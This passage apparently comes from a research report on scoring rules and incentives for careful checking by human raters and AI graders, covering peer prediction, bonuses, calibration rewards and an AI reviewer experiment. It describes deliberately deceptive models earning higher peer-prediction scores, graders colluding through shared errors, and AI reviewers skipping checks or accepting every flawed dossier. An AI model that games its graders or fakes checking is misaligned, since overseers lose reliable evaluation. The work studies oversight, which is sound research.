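They point out that even a good score tends to have a low correlation with a yes/no outcome, but that can't explain the negative correlations, which mean that wrong answers tended to score higher. Averages over whole subjects look better, with a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, but the correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A designer who has a competent 7-billion-parameter judge would do better to ask it directly, unless the models it judges are trying to deceive it.

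### Training on the scores

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores to answers with low ones. The expert was the smallest SmolLM. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's ratings.

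The same training had little effect on a Llama model that hadn't been through the deceptive training. The experiment is therefore evidence that peer prediction can undo deliberate damage, but not that it can make an ordinary model more accurate.

The participants that produced the scores were also mostly honest, since only one of the four was instructed to deceive. When two or three of the four were deceptive and the expert was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the deceptive participants got the higher scores. Results were better with a 360-million-parameter expert, although they were mixed when three participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

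Their theory doesn't include hidden effort either. Each participant starts with a private answer that took no effort to find, and decides only whether to report or distort it. A more informative answer can earn a higher score, which might reward a model for working harder, but the paper doesn't compare that gain with the extra effort. The participants also answer questions rather than grade answers. The expert's role is the closest to a grader's. The method includes a score that could reward the expert for accurate probabilities, but the experiments don't use that score for training.

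### What shared training data does

Many language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they may make the same mistakes. Miller and colleagues assume that graders' findings are independent once the item's true quality is fixed. If the findings aren't independent, agreement between graders is a poor guide to their accuracy and care.

Suppose two graders are each right 90% of the time but always make the same mistakes. They agree on every item and earn 0.385 under the formula of Dasgupta and Ghosh, compared with 0.205 for graders whose mistakes are independent. Two copies of a model that always gives the same verdict would also agree on every item. They would earn 0.385 whether they checked carefully or simply flagged the shortest 26% of answers, so the reward would give them no reason to check.

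A grader can score lower for being right when the other grader is wrong, just as it can when a reference verdict is wrong. Suppose again that half of the flawed answers contain a persuasive argument. The first grader always accepts these arguments, but both graders otherwise check carefully and independently. The second grader scores 0.120 per item if it accepts the arguments too, but only 0.090 if it learns not to be persuaded by them.

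Qiu and colleagues' theorems don't require models to make independent mistakes, because they define an "honest" answer as whatever the model privately believes. If several models believe the same falsehood, each can honestly report it and help the expert predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains approximately the best policy when models have different views of the world, provided there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population. That result protects against lies aimed at one expert's peculiarities, but not against an error that the whole population shares. Participants from different model families are probably less alike than copies of one model, but they can still have learned the same error from the same web pages.

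## How human raters respond to scoring and bonuses

The calculations so far assume a grader who understands the payment rule, wants the highest average reward and becomes more accurate by working harder. Economists and psychologists have tested these assumptions, mostly on students and online workers. People respond to bonuses, but they often misreport their beliefs, and extra effort may prevent few mistakes on hard problems.

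### Risk aversion and lottery payments

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reports earn the most on average, but many people would accept a lower average in return for steadier pay. Under the quadratic rule, they can make their pay steadier by reporting a probability nearer to 50% than the one they believe. A rater who honestly reports a 20% chance that an answer is flawed earns 0.36 if it is flawed and 0.96 if it is sound, while a report of 50% earns 0.75 either way.

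Suppose the value of a payment to the grader rises with the square root of the amount. The grader then does best to report 26% when it believes 20%, 65% when it believes 69.2%, and 7% when it believes 2.7%. So the designer, who sees only the reports, will see a smaller difference between suspicious and safe answers than the grader believes there is.

The standard repair is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed a method that works whatever the person's attitude to risk. With a quadratic score, it has four steps:

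1. The grader reports a probability r.
2. The designer learns the answer and calculates the squared error, (y − r)².
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1.
4. The grader wins the prize if the error is smaller than the random number.

The grader's chance of winning the prize is 1 − (y − r)², which is the quadratic score. There is no intermediate payment, so any grader who wants the prize should maximise the chance of winning it.

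Lottery payments can also strengthen the incentive to check. Under the V-shaped rule with ordinary payments, the square-root grader who doesn't check prefers the safer bet on "sound". This grader's incentive to check is 0.14, on a scale where the full cap is worth 1 to them. Paying the same scores as chances of winning the cap brings the incentive back to 0.16.

### Explaining the rule can make reports less honest

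Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the lottery method on students in Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the probability that it had picked the red one. The students then reported that probability for a chance to win $8. To report honestly, they only had to copy the number, so any other answer counted as false.

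Each group had about 60 students. All the groups heard that honest reports gave the best chance of winning, but they differed in what else they learned about the payment. The last two columns cover only the rounds in which the stated probability wasn't 50%.

| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports, not 50% | Reports moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
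| Chance of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A verbal description of the procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Experience made false reports more common. A fifth group started without the numbers, but after each round its members saw what chance of winning they had earned. Their share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

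Misreporting only slightly reduced the students' chance of winning. If the chance of red is 20%, reporting 30% lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but raises the chance of winning if the urn turns out to be red from 36% to 51%. Some students wrote that they had stuck to 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain this. Danz and colleagues measured each student's attitude to risk and found that it didn't predict false reports. They found the same with ordinary quadratic payments, where 39.2% of reports were false with the numbers and 25.6% without them. Lottery payments are meant to correct for risk aversion, so they may not address the main reason for reports near 50%. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards 50%, but it only reanalyses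 the original data.

The bias can make real differences look smaller. In a second experiment, participants stated their chance of having won a tournament. Men were 15 percentage points more confident than women who performed equally well when participants didn't see the payment numbers, but only 4 points more confident when they did. A designer who compares two AI models by the average flaw probability that graders report could underestimate the gap in the same way.

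The further graders move their reports toward 50%, the weaker their incentive to check. If a grader moves every report a fraction α of the way to 50%, the incentive under the quadratic rule is multiplied by 1 − α². Danz and colleagues estimate an average α of 0.29 when the true probability is 20% or 80%, which would lower the incentive in the running example only from 0.085 to 0.078. But a grader who always reports 50% has an α of 1 and gains nothing from checking.

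Hiding the numbers produced the most honest reports, but it works poorly for a designer who wants effort, because graders have less reason to check when they don't know what a check is worth. Danz and colleagues also suggest that simpler questions with a fixed prize leave less room for hedging. The V-shaped rule is similar, since graders can't hedge by reporting 50%.

### Bonuses for finding mistakes

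Unlike the urn experiment, which tested honesty, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested care, using something very like planted errors. The researchers hired 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. Everyone could earn 50 cents, and some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. This experiment had a comparison group without a bonus, whereas everyone in the golden-question experiment could earn one.

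Workers who could earn the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average, or 6.5% of the total. But workers who got the extra dollar regardless of what they found also caught 1.3 more. Both results were only just statistically significant by the usual standard, using one-sided tests.

The unconditional dollar may have worked because employers on Mechanical Turk can still reject bad work, which costs the worker the fee and damages their approval rating. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee, and workers with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer. A rater who fears rejection has a reason to check even without a scoring rule. The conditional bonus still achieved the improvement for less money, since workers who missed the target didn't receive it.

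Earlier experiments with bonuses gave conflicting results. According to Ho and colleagues, Mason and Watts found that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not do them better. Shaw and colleagues compared fourteen schemes and saw little difference in quality, but their bonuses were only 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) reports that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues point out that the smallest bonus in that experiment was four times the base pay, and that there was no group without a bonus.

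These results largely fit a model in which each check takes a fixed amount of effort. A bonus too small to make up for that effort has no effect, and raising a bonus that is already large enough has little further effect. The model doesn't explain why a tiny bonus can do harm. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students paid very little for each correct answer did worse than students offered no bonus. Some psychologists think that small payments weaken people's own desire to do well.

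Whether bonuses help also depends on the task. Ho and colleagues tried four tasks and found that bonuses helped only on those where people who spent longer did better work. They recommend checking for this relationship before paying bonuses. The check is easy, but it can mislead if struggling workers take the longest.

### When more effort doesn't prevent mistakes

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether very large payments prevent well-known errors of reasoning. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people often get wrong. A correct answer could earn some students $1.30 and others $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income. The larger bonus increased the time students spent on each question by 39% but clearly improved accuracy on only one kind of question.

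| Task | Correct with a $1.30 bonus | Correct with a $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Medical or accident risks, stated as probabilities | 11% | 8% |
| The same risks, stated as counts with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Testing an abstract rule about cards | 19% | 14% |
| Testing a rule about the drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. On another task, the larger bonus didn't make students' estimates less dependent on an irrelevant number they had just seen.

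The questions about risk are almost the same as the problem a grader faces when flaws are rare. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance of cancer after a positive test is 7.8%. People often ignore the rarity of the disease and answer 80%. When the question used probabilities, only about one student in twelve came within 5 percentage points of the correct figure, with more than a month's income at stake.

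If 1% of answers are flawed, a grader whose check raises an alarm should report an 8.3% chance that the answer is flawed, but many people would probably report a much higher number. The designer could instead ask the grader whether the check raised an alarm and then calculate the probability, as Miller and colleagues do in their peer-prediction scheme.

Enke and colleagues also found that, within each payment group, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about 1 percentage point more likely to get it right. Only one of the two questions counted for pay, so if the extra minute caused that improvement, it was worth about 65 cents to a student with the large bonus and less than a cent to a student with the small one. That may be why the small bonus produced no more effort than no bonus.

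These were short reasoning problems, and the students got no feedback to learn from. Graders with months of practice might do better. But the students tried harder and still made the mistake, which is good evidence against assuming that a large enough reward will fix one.

### Research that strengthens belief in a wrong answer

Judging a model's answer adds another difficulty, because the grader may already expect the model to be right. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to judge answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The 48 questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew the model was usually but not always right.

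For each question, participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw the model's choice and its reasoning, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received research suggestions from the model.

The model was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers finished with 74% right without suggestions and 73% with them. Someone who accepted every answer from the model would therefore have done at least as well as someone who spent about 16 hours on research. As with rare errors, a flat fee for each correct verdict would have given these graders no incentive to do the research.

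Online research usually made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Lack of expertise probably contributed, since specialists judged that when the model was wrong, only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

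The research was of some use, because confidence rose less when the model was wrong. A V-shaped rule with its kink at the model's 25% error rate could in principle reward this information. But a grader would have to recognise that finding only weak support for an answer counts against it, and these freelancers tended to treat it as reassurance.

People can also seem to oversee a model well without being able to spot its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. This strategy does better than the person or the model alone as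 long as each can answer questions the other can't. As the model improves, the strategy becomes the same as accepting all of its answers.

Debate experiments often avoid this problem by making blind trust useless. Michael and colleagues (2023) compared judges who watched a debate with judges who heard from a single expert. Recchia and colleagues note that judges did better with debate in that experiment and in one by Khan and colleagues (2024), but that the single experts argued for the correct answer only half the time. A judge who always believed such an expert would do no better than chance.

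A balanced experiment, in which half the answers are wrong, also gives judges an unusually strong incentive to be careful, because the maximum incentive shrinks as errors become rarer. If a check is right 90% of the time, the incentive to do it can be up to 50 times as large in a balanced experiment as when grading a model that is right 99% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than just seeing a frontier model's preferred answer.

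The experiments described so far also don't show which scoring rule to choose, because none of them tested whether the V-shaped rule makes people check a frontier model's work more carefully than the quadratic rule does. Danz and colleagues compared explanations of a rule, Ho and colleagues compared bonuses, and Recchia and colleagues compared research aids.

### Knowing that an AI will assess the work

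A designer can save a lot of money by having an AI assess raters' work, but people may work differently for an AI. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, asked 208 people on Prolific to write captions for 20 pictures. The best 30% of captions for each picture each earned a dollar. About half the participants knew that ChatGPT would choose the winners, and the rest knew that a person would. Afterwards, ChatGPT and human graders scored every caption from 0 to 9.

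| Average result | Human assessor | ChatGPT assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Length of caption | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time spent | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Score from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Score from human graders | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The scores conflict on which group wrote better captions. At equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders scored captions written for ChatGPT lower, by 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations. But participants chose how much to write, so comparing captions at equal length leaves out part of how they responded to the assessor.

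Longer captions also received higher scores, by about 1 point from the human graders and half a point from ChatGPT for every extra 100 characters. The longer captions may have been more accurate and detailed, but a bonus based on either score would still give people a reason to pad their work.

The difference in pasting is less certain than it looks. Based on Almog and colleagues' figures, 26 people who pasted text in nearly every round did about three quarters of all the pasting. The gap between the two groups equals the pasting of only about ten such people. Pasting is also an imperfect measure of outside help, since people can paste their own writing or retype a chatbot's.

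### When raters hand the work to a language model

Asking people whether they used a chatbot misses many who did. Only 13 of the 208 participants said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. Almog and colleagues then offered participants a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would mark any of their own captions as AI-written, and 29 predicted that it would. Those 29 included half of the participants who had pasted the most.

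Almog and colleagues also cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) that about 30% of people doing a summarising task on Prolific used a language model. Restricting copying and pasting roughly halved that share. Both studies involved writing, and a rater who only has to choose "flawed" or "sound" can enter a chatbot's verdict without pasting anything.

A chatbot weakens the incentive to check carefully because a rater can copy its verdicts instead of guessing blindly. In the running example, suppose a chatbot gives the right verdict on 80% of flawed answers and 80% of sound ones. Under the V-shaped rule, a rater who copies it earns 0.32 on average and a rater who checks carefully earns 0.36, so the incentive to check is only 0.04, compared with 0.16 without the chatbot. If a check costs the rater 5 cents, the payment cap has to rise from about 31 cents to $1.25. If the chatbot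 is as accurate as the rater, no payment cap is high enough, and the designer is paying a person for verdicts it could get directly from a model.

Peer prediction can make the problem worse, because raters can agree by copying a shared chatbot, as they can with any other signal that takes little effort to get. If the chatbot always gives the same verdict on the same item, two raters who copy it each earn 0.435 per item under Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, more than twice as much as careful raters.

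The designer could instead base pay on planted errors that popular chatbots miss, mixed with answers known to be sound. A rater who copies a chatbot would then earn no more than one who guesses, so raters would again have the full incentive to check. The designer would need to choose errors that a careful person can still find, and replace them as chatbots improve.

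## What effort and reward mean for an AI evaluator

A human rater weighs the effort of a check against a bonus or the fear of rejection. A language model isn't paid and doesn't get tired from reading an extra page. If a designer gives an AI grader a score of 0.36, the score matters only if it changes what the model does, which can happen through training or the instructions in the model's prompt.

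In training, the model grades many items, a program scores its reports, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever preceded a high score more likely. This works even if the model is never told about the scoring rule. The model keeps the resulting habits after training ends and the scoring stops.

The designer can write in a prompt that each lookup takes three minutes and that a missed error makes the client lose ten hours. These figures impose no actual penalty on the model and don't change its parameters. It may still reason about them, as it would in a word problem, and check more or less as a result.

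Training and prompting have different weaknesses. Danz and colleagues found that people reported less honestly when they saw the payment numbers. Training avoids that problem because a proper rule can shape a model that couldn't explain the rule, but it can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows sometimes. A prompt takes effect immediately, but only if the model understands the stated costs and acts on them.

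### What a model's effort consists of

For a model, effort is computation, much of which goes into reading and writing tokens, or word fragments. A grader can also call tools, for example to run a program or open a source, and so inspect more lines of the work. Software outside the model can count the tokens, tool calls and lines opened, whereas no employer can count a human rater's attention.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) used such a count in an experiment on AI reviewers. The reviewer had to request a company's accounts from a server one line at a time. The server logged every request, so the log shows which lines the reviewer never saw.

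A designer who can see effort can require it directly, without a scoring rule. For example, the designer can throw out any verdict on a program that the grader never ran. The designer can also decide how much checking to require. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model compared pairs of attempts at computer tasks. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria raised the share to 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead sends verdicts above an uncertainty threshold to a web search, and then to a person if the search doesn't settle them.

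But a log records only the actions around a check, so it can't prove that the check took place. A model can retrieve every line of a company's accounts without comparing any of them with the draft. If the designer rewards the number of lookups, training makes the model do more of them, whether or not it uses the results.

A reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its verdict, is even weaker evidence of checking. A model can claim to have compared every figure with the source in the same few tokens whether or not it did. In one part of Lijo's experiment, the reviewer called the drafter's stated error rate unverified and then looked up nothing in 26 of 40 reviews.

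A short trace also doesn't prove that the model was careless, because the model does some of the work internally before it writes anything. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a judge that reads a solution and, without writing any reasoning, gives the probability that it is correct. That judge can't skimp on an item, because it applies the same fixed procedure to every one.

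### Charging the model for tokens

Designers who want shorter reviews can subtract a price for length from the training reward:

reward = S(r, y) − λT

where S(r, y) is the score for reporting r when the answer turns out to be y, T is the number of tokens and λ is the price of one token. The effort condition for human raters carries over. Training favours the careful check only if the check raises the expected score by more than λ times the extra tokens.

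Suppose a careful check takes 1,000 more tokens than giving a verdict without reading the answer. Training then favours checking only if the penalty per 1,000 tokens is smaller than the effort incentive. Under the V-shaped rule, the effort incentive is 0.16 if 20% of answers are flawed and 0.008 if 1% are. A penalty of 0.01 would therefore still favour checking in the first case but would train the evaluator to skip the check in the second.

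The payment cap matters much less for an AI evaluator, because handing out reward in training costs no money. Multiplying both the scores and the penalty per token by a thousand doesn't strengthen the incentive, since GRPO, the training method described earlier, divides rewards by their spread. The incentive depends on the size of the score relative to the penalty, which the designer can set to zero. Any positive effort incentive then favours checking, whereas a human rater who finds checking tiresome needs an incentive large enough to outweigh the effort.

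The remaining obstacle is noise. A verdict given without reading the item is sometimes right and a careful one is sometimes wrong, so the training program needs many comparisons to detect the benefit of checking. The table shows how many items it needs, as calculated for this report, if it compares one careful review of each item with one done without reading it. The benefit counts as detected when the average gain is twice its standard error.

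| Rule | Gain from checking, 20% flawed | Items needed | Gain from checking, 1% flawed | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each correct verdict | 0.10 | 100 | 0 | no number is enough |
| Quadratic | 0.085 | 36 | 0.0007 | 1,700 |
| V-shaped | 0.16 | 25 | 0.008 | 560 |

Rare errors remain a problem even for a grader that needs no compensation for effort. The flat fee rewards every report equally, so training on it can't reinforce careful checking. The other two rules need far more data.

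### Quadratic rewards in training

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually pays a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a quadratic term, also called a Brier score. Their model answers a question, analyses how likely the answer is to be right, and states that probability as q. Its reward is

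c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the best report is q = p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true chance.

Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, can encourage this. A logarithmic penalty has a similar fault even with the first term in place. If the model honestly reports its chance of success p, its expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores zero, so it has a higher expected reward than an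 honest guess at 50%.

A grader that judges someone else's work can't use these loopholes, because it doesn't control whether the work is right.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way and compared it with one trained only on correctness. In a third setup, they kept the second model's answers and trained a separate classifier to predict which were right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Lower is better for both calibration error and the Brier score.

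| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Factual questions, correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Factual questions, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Maths, correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Maths, separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

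The quadratic term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other datasets, the model trained on factual questions had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 with the correctness reward. An error of 0.21 is still large for anyone who wants to act on the stated probabilities.

A grader that checked nothing could also get most of the improvement. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and reports 62.1% on every question has a Brier score of 0.235. The score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, and only the part of that drop below 0.235 requires knowing which answers are wrong. In maths, reporting the same probability on every question would achieve about three quarters of the gain. For the same reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor refuse to rank judges by calibration error.

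The results also give a rough estimate of the value of one kind of checking. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its average output on the factual questions fell from 249 tokens to 113. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points and its Brier score worsened by 0.02, so the 136 tokens of analysis added about 0.024 to the reward. Training with a penalty on length would therefore keep the analysis only if the penalty were below about 0.18 of reward per 1,000 tokens, give or take the rounding in the published scores.

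Under the correctness reward, any penalty per token would eliminate the analysis. Asking the model trained only on correctness for the same analysis raised its output from 92 tokens to 224, while its accuracy slipped from 63.0% to 62.3%. Its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, which is another reason not to assume that a long trace reflects a careful check.

Other researchers have varied the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for models that choose from a list and never put their confidence into words. The model gives each option a a probability p_a and picks one at random according to those probabilities. It then receives c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the random choice, a basic training method called REINFORCE changes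 the model in the direction

Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − p_a)²

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the model's parameters. The right side is half the step that reduces the Brier score fastest. If the reward were c_a alone, training would push the likelier option towards 100% however uncertain it was, so *Narrow Decision Models* expects the resulting model to be overconfident.

### How developers train judges

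The models in those experiments answer questions. Developers who train models as judges often use a reward closer to the flat fee. *J1* (2025) uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes by comparing the judge's verdict with a known correct one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewards judges for matching the scores of a stronger "gold-standard" judge, so they can also learn that judge's mistakes.

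*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) trains a judge of mathematical proofs with a reward of 1 or 0. The judge improved, but the paper suggests that it mainly learned to recognise the style of bad proofs, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated. If so, the reward strengthened a low-effort signal that happened to work on those proofs. A different scoring rule might not have prevented this, because scoring rules reward accuracy however the judge achieves it.

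Agnihotri and Kapoor corrected their judge's raw probabilities with two parameters fitted on 1,024 labelled answers, without rewarding the judge. They then used the corrected probabilities as the reward for training a small Qwen model to solve maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% it reached when they trained it on the answer key. A random reward added only 0.65 points.

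During that training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, half that of the same underlying model read in the ordinary way. But on problems the small model usually failed, the judge gave the small model's answers an average 28% chance of being right, when only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge. Their results suggest that a designer with about a thousand reliable labels can get useful probabilities without an incentive scheme, at least for questions the judge can settle with a fixed amount of computation.

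None of these experiments tested whether a proper scoring rule makes a judge look up more sources or read more of an answer, and the closest evidence comes from a prompt.

### An AI reviewer with stated costs

Lijo's reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs on the finances of three companies. Each brief gave three figures per company, from filings published after the model's training data ended. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could check every figure in a brief with nine lookups.

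In the prompt, a lookup counted as 3 minutes of work and a wrong figure that reached the client counted as a loss of 10 hours. A full check therefore used 27 minutes and could save 600, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contained an error. The experiment had 540 separate sessions, and Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run.

In 120 of the reviews, the prompt gave the drafter's true error rate. In 96% of these, the reviewer looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of reviews. It looked up every line in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all reviews from 10% upwards. The switch from checking nothing to checking everything happened near the 4.5% error rate implied by the costs. At 2%, the reviewer wrote out the cost comparison in every review where it looked up at most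 one line.

This all-or-nothing pattern resembles the hidden-effort model, but partial checks would have been worthwhile. In a separate test, Lijo limited the number of lookups and found that the reviewer caught 32% of errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The table uses those rates to calculate the expected loss per draft in minutes, counting both lookups and missed errors.

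| Error rate | No lookups | One lookup | Three lookups | Nine lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.0 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 27.0 |
| 5% | 30.0 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| 10% | 60.0 | 43.8 | 40.2 | 27.0 |

A single lookup would have been the best choice at both 2% and 5%, but it would have saved less than four minutes per draft compared with the better of the two extremes.

The more worrying result came from understating the error rate. Lijo gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%, and stated the rate correctly in one condition and as 3% in another. With the correct rate, the reviewer made at least one lookup in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. With the false rate, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the prompt, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft on lookups but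 lost 135 minutes per draft to wrong figures.

Checking nothing is the better of the two extremes when the true rate is 3%, so the false figure caused the harm. An instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped, since 17.5% of briefs still went out with a wrong figure.

The lookup log also shows that, across the three conditions, the reviewer corrected the error all 20 times it looked up a line exposing it. The other 16 errors got through in reviews where it never opened such a line. So in this task, the reviewer was able to find the errors and failed only through lack of effort.

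A designer who states an error rate in a prompt should therefore have good evidence for it. Lijo estimates that it takes about 67 audited drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%. If in doubt, it is better to overstate the rate than to understate it. In Lijo's theoretical model, a checker who takes κ minutes on average to find an error when there is one loses 6.7κ minutes per draft by believing a rate ten times too low, and 1.4κ by believing one ten times too high. The designer can also leave the rate out. When the prompt gave no rate, the reviewer checked every line of all 20 drafts.

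The experiment is small and covers only one reviewer model and one kind of task. Its single independent author used Claude models both as subjects and to help prepare the paper. All the errors were planted, because the AI drafter made none of its own in 140 briefs. The experiment is evidence that a current model can adjust its checking to costs in a prompt, which is also a way of following instructions. It involved no training and no scoring rule, so it does not show whether training on a score would have the same effect.

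### Did effort fail, or ability?

In another test, AI graders accepted every flawed item. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, studied AI systems that change the settings of computer networks. After each change, a second model judges whether readings from the network's routers show that the change worked.

Zhang and colleagues took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each. The first contained an outdated reading, the second contained a reading that a later one contradicted, the third presented a summary as raw output, and the fourth attributed a result to the wrong command. Two verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every dossier three times. Both accepted all 24 altered dossiers every time, along with the six sound ones. A simple program with rules for these four defects rejected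 all 24.

The verifiers' consistency doesn't show that they checked carefully, but the result doesn't prove that they made no effort either. They may have read the dossiers closely and missed the defects, or noticed them without realising that such defects were grounds for rejection. Lijo's lookup log could separate lack of effort from lack of ability, but here the whole dossier was already in the prompt, so there were no lookups to count.

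A designer could find out whether the verifier has the ability by asking it narrower questions, such as whether each reading is more recent than the last change. If it answers correctly, it has the ability, and the fault lies in how it searches or in its instructions about what to look for. If it still answers incorrectly, a larger reward for care is unlikely to help. For defects this easy to define, the rule-based program works better than either.

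Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked 18 models whether an AI system's output met a specific requirement. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on outputs that met the requirement and on those that didn't. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7% and human annotators scored 94.5%. On records of coding work, which averaged 49,400 tokens, the best model score was 89.4% and human annotators scored 90.5%.

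These figures limit how strongly any reward can encourage effort. The largest possible effort incentive is proportional to 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of a careful check. With 89.4% accuracy and 20% of answers flawed, it is 0.158. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 51.6% on the research reports, so its incentive would be 0.006.

Measured accuracy also depends on effort. Peng and colleagues found that models were less accurate when they had to judge several requirements at once, and more accurate when the final verdict was the majority verdict from several attempts. A low score may therefore come from a capable model that used too little computation on each judgment.

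### Training the solver and the auditor together

So far the share of flawed answers has been held constant. Agarwal and colleagues let it change by training the solver, which writes the answers, alongside the auditor. In their simplest version, an audit always reveals the truth.

The solver receives r_A for an answer that passes an audit or escapes one, and r_M for one that an audit finds to be flawed. It also gains Ω from each flawed answer, because ordinary training may favour a plausible wrong answer over an admission of ignorance. If the auditor checks a share s of the answers, a sound answer is better for the solver than a flawed one by

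s(r_A − r_M) − Ω

The auditor receives r_catch for catching a flaw, loses r_fp for auditing a sound answer, and loses r_audit for every audit. If a share p of the answers is sound, an audit changes its expected reward by

(1 − p)r_catch − p × r_fp − r_audit

Neither side has a reason to change when both expressions are zero. That happens at

p = (r_catch − r_audit) ÷ (r_catch + r_fp) and s = Ω ÷ (r_A − r_M)

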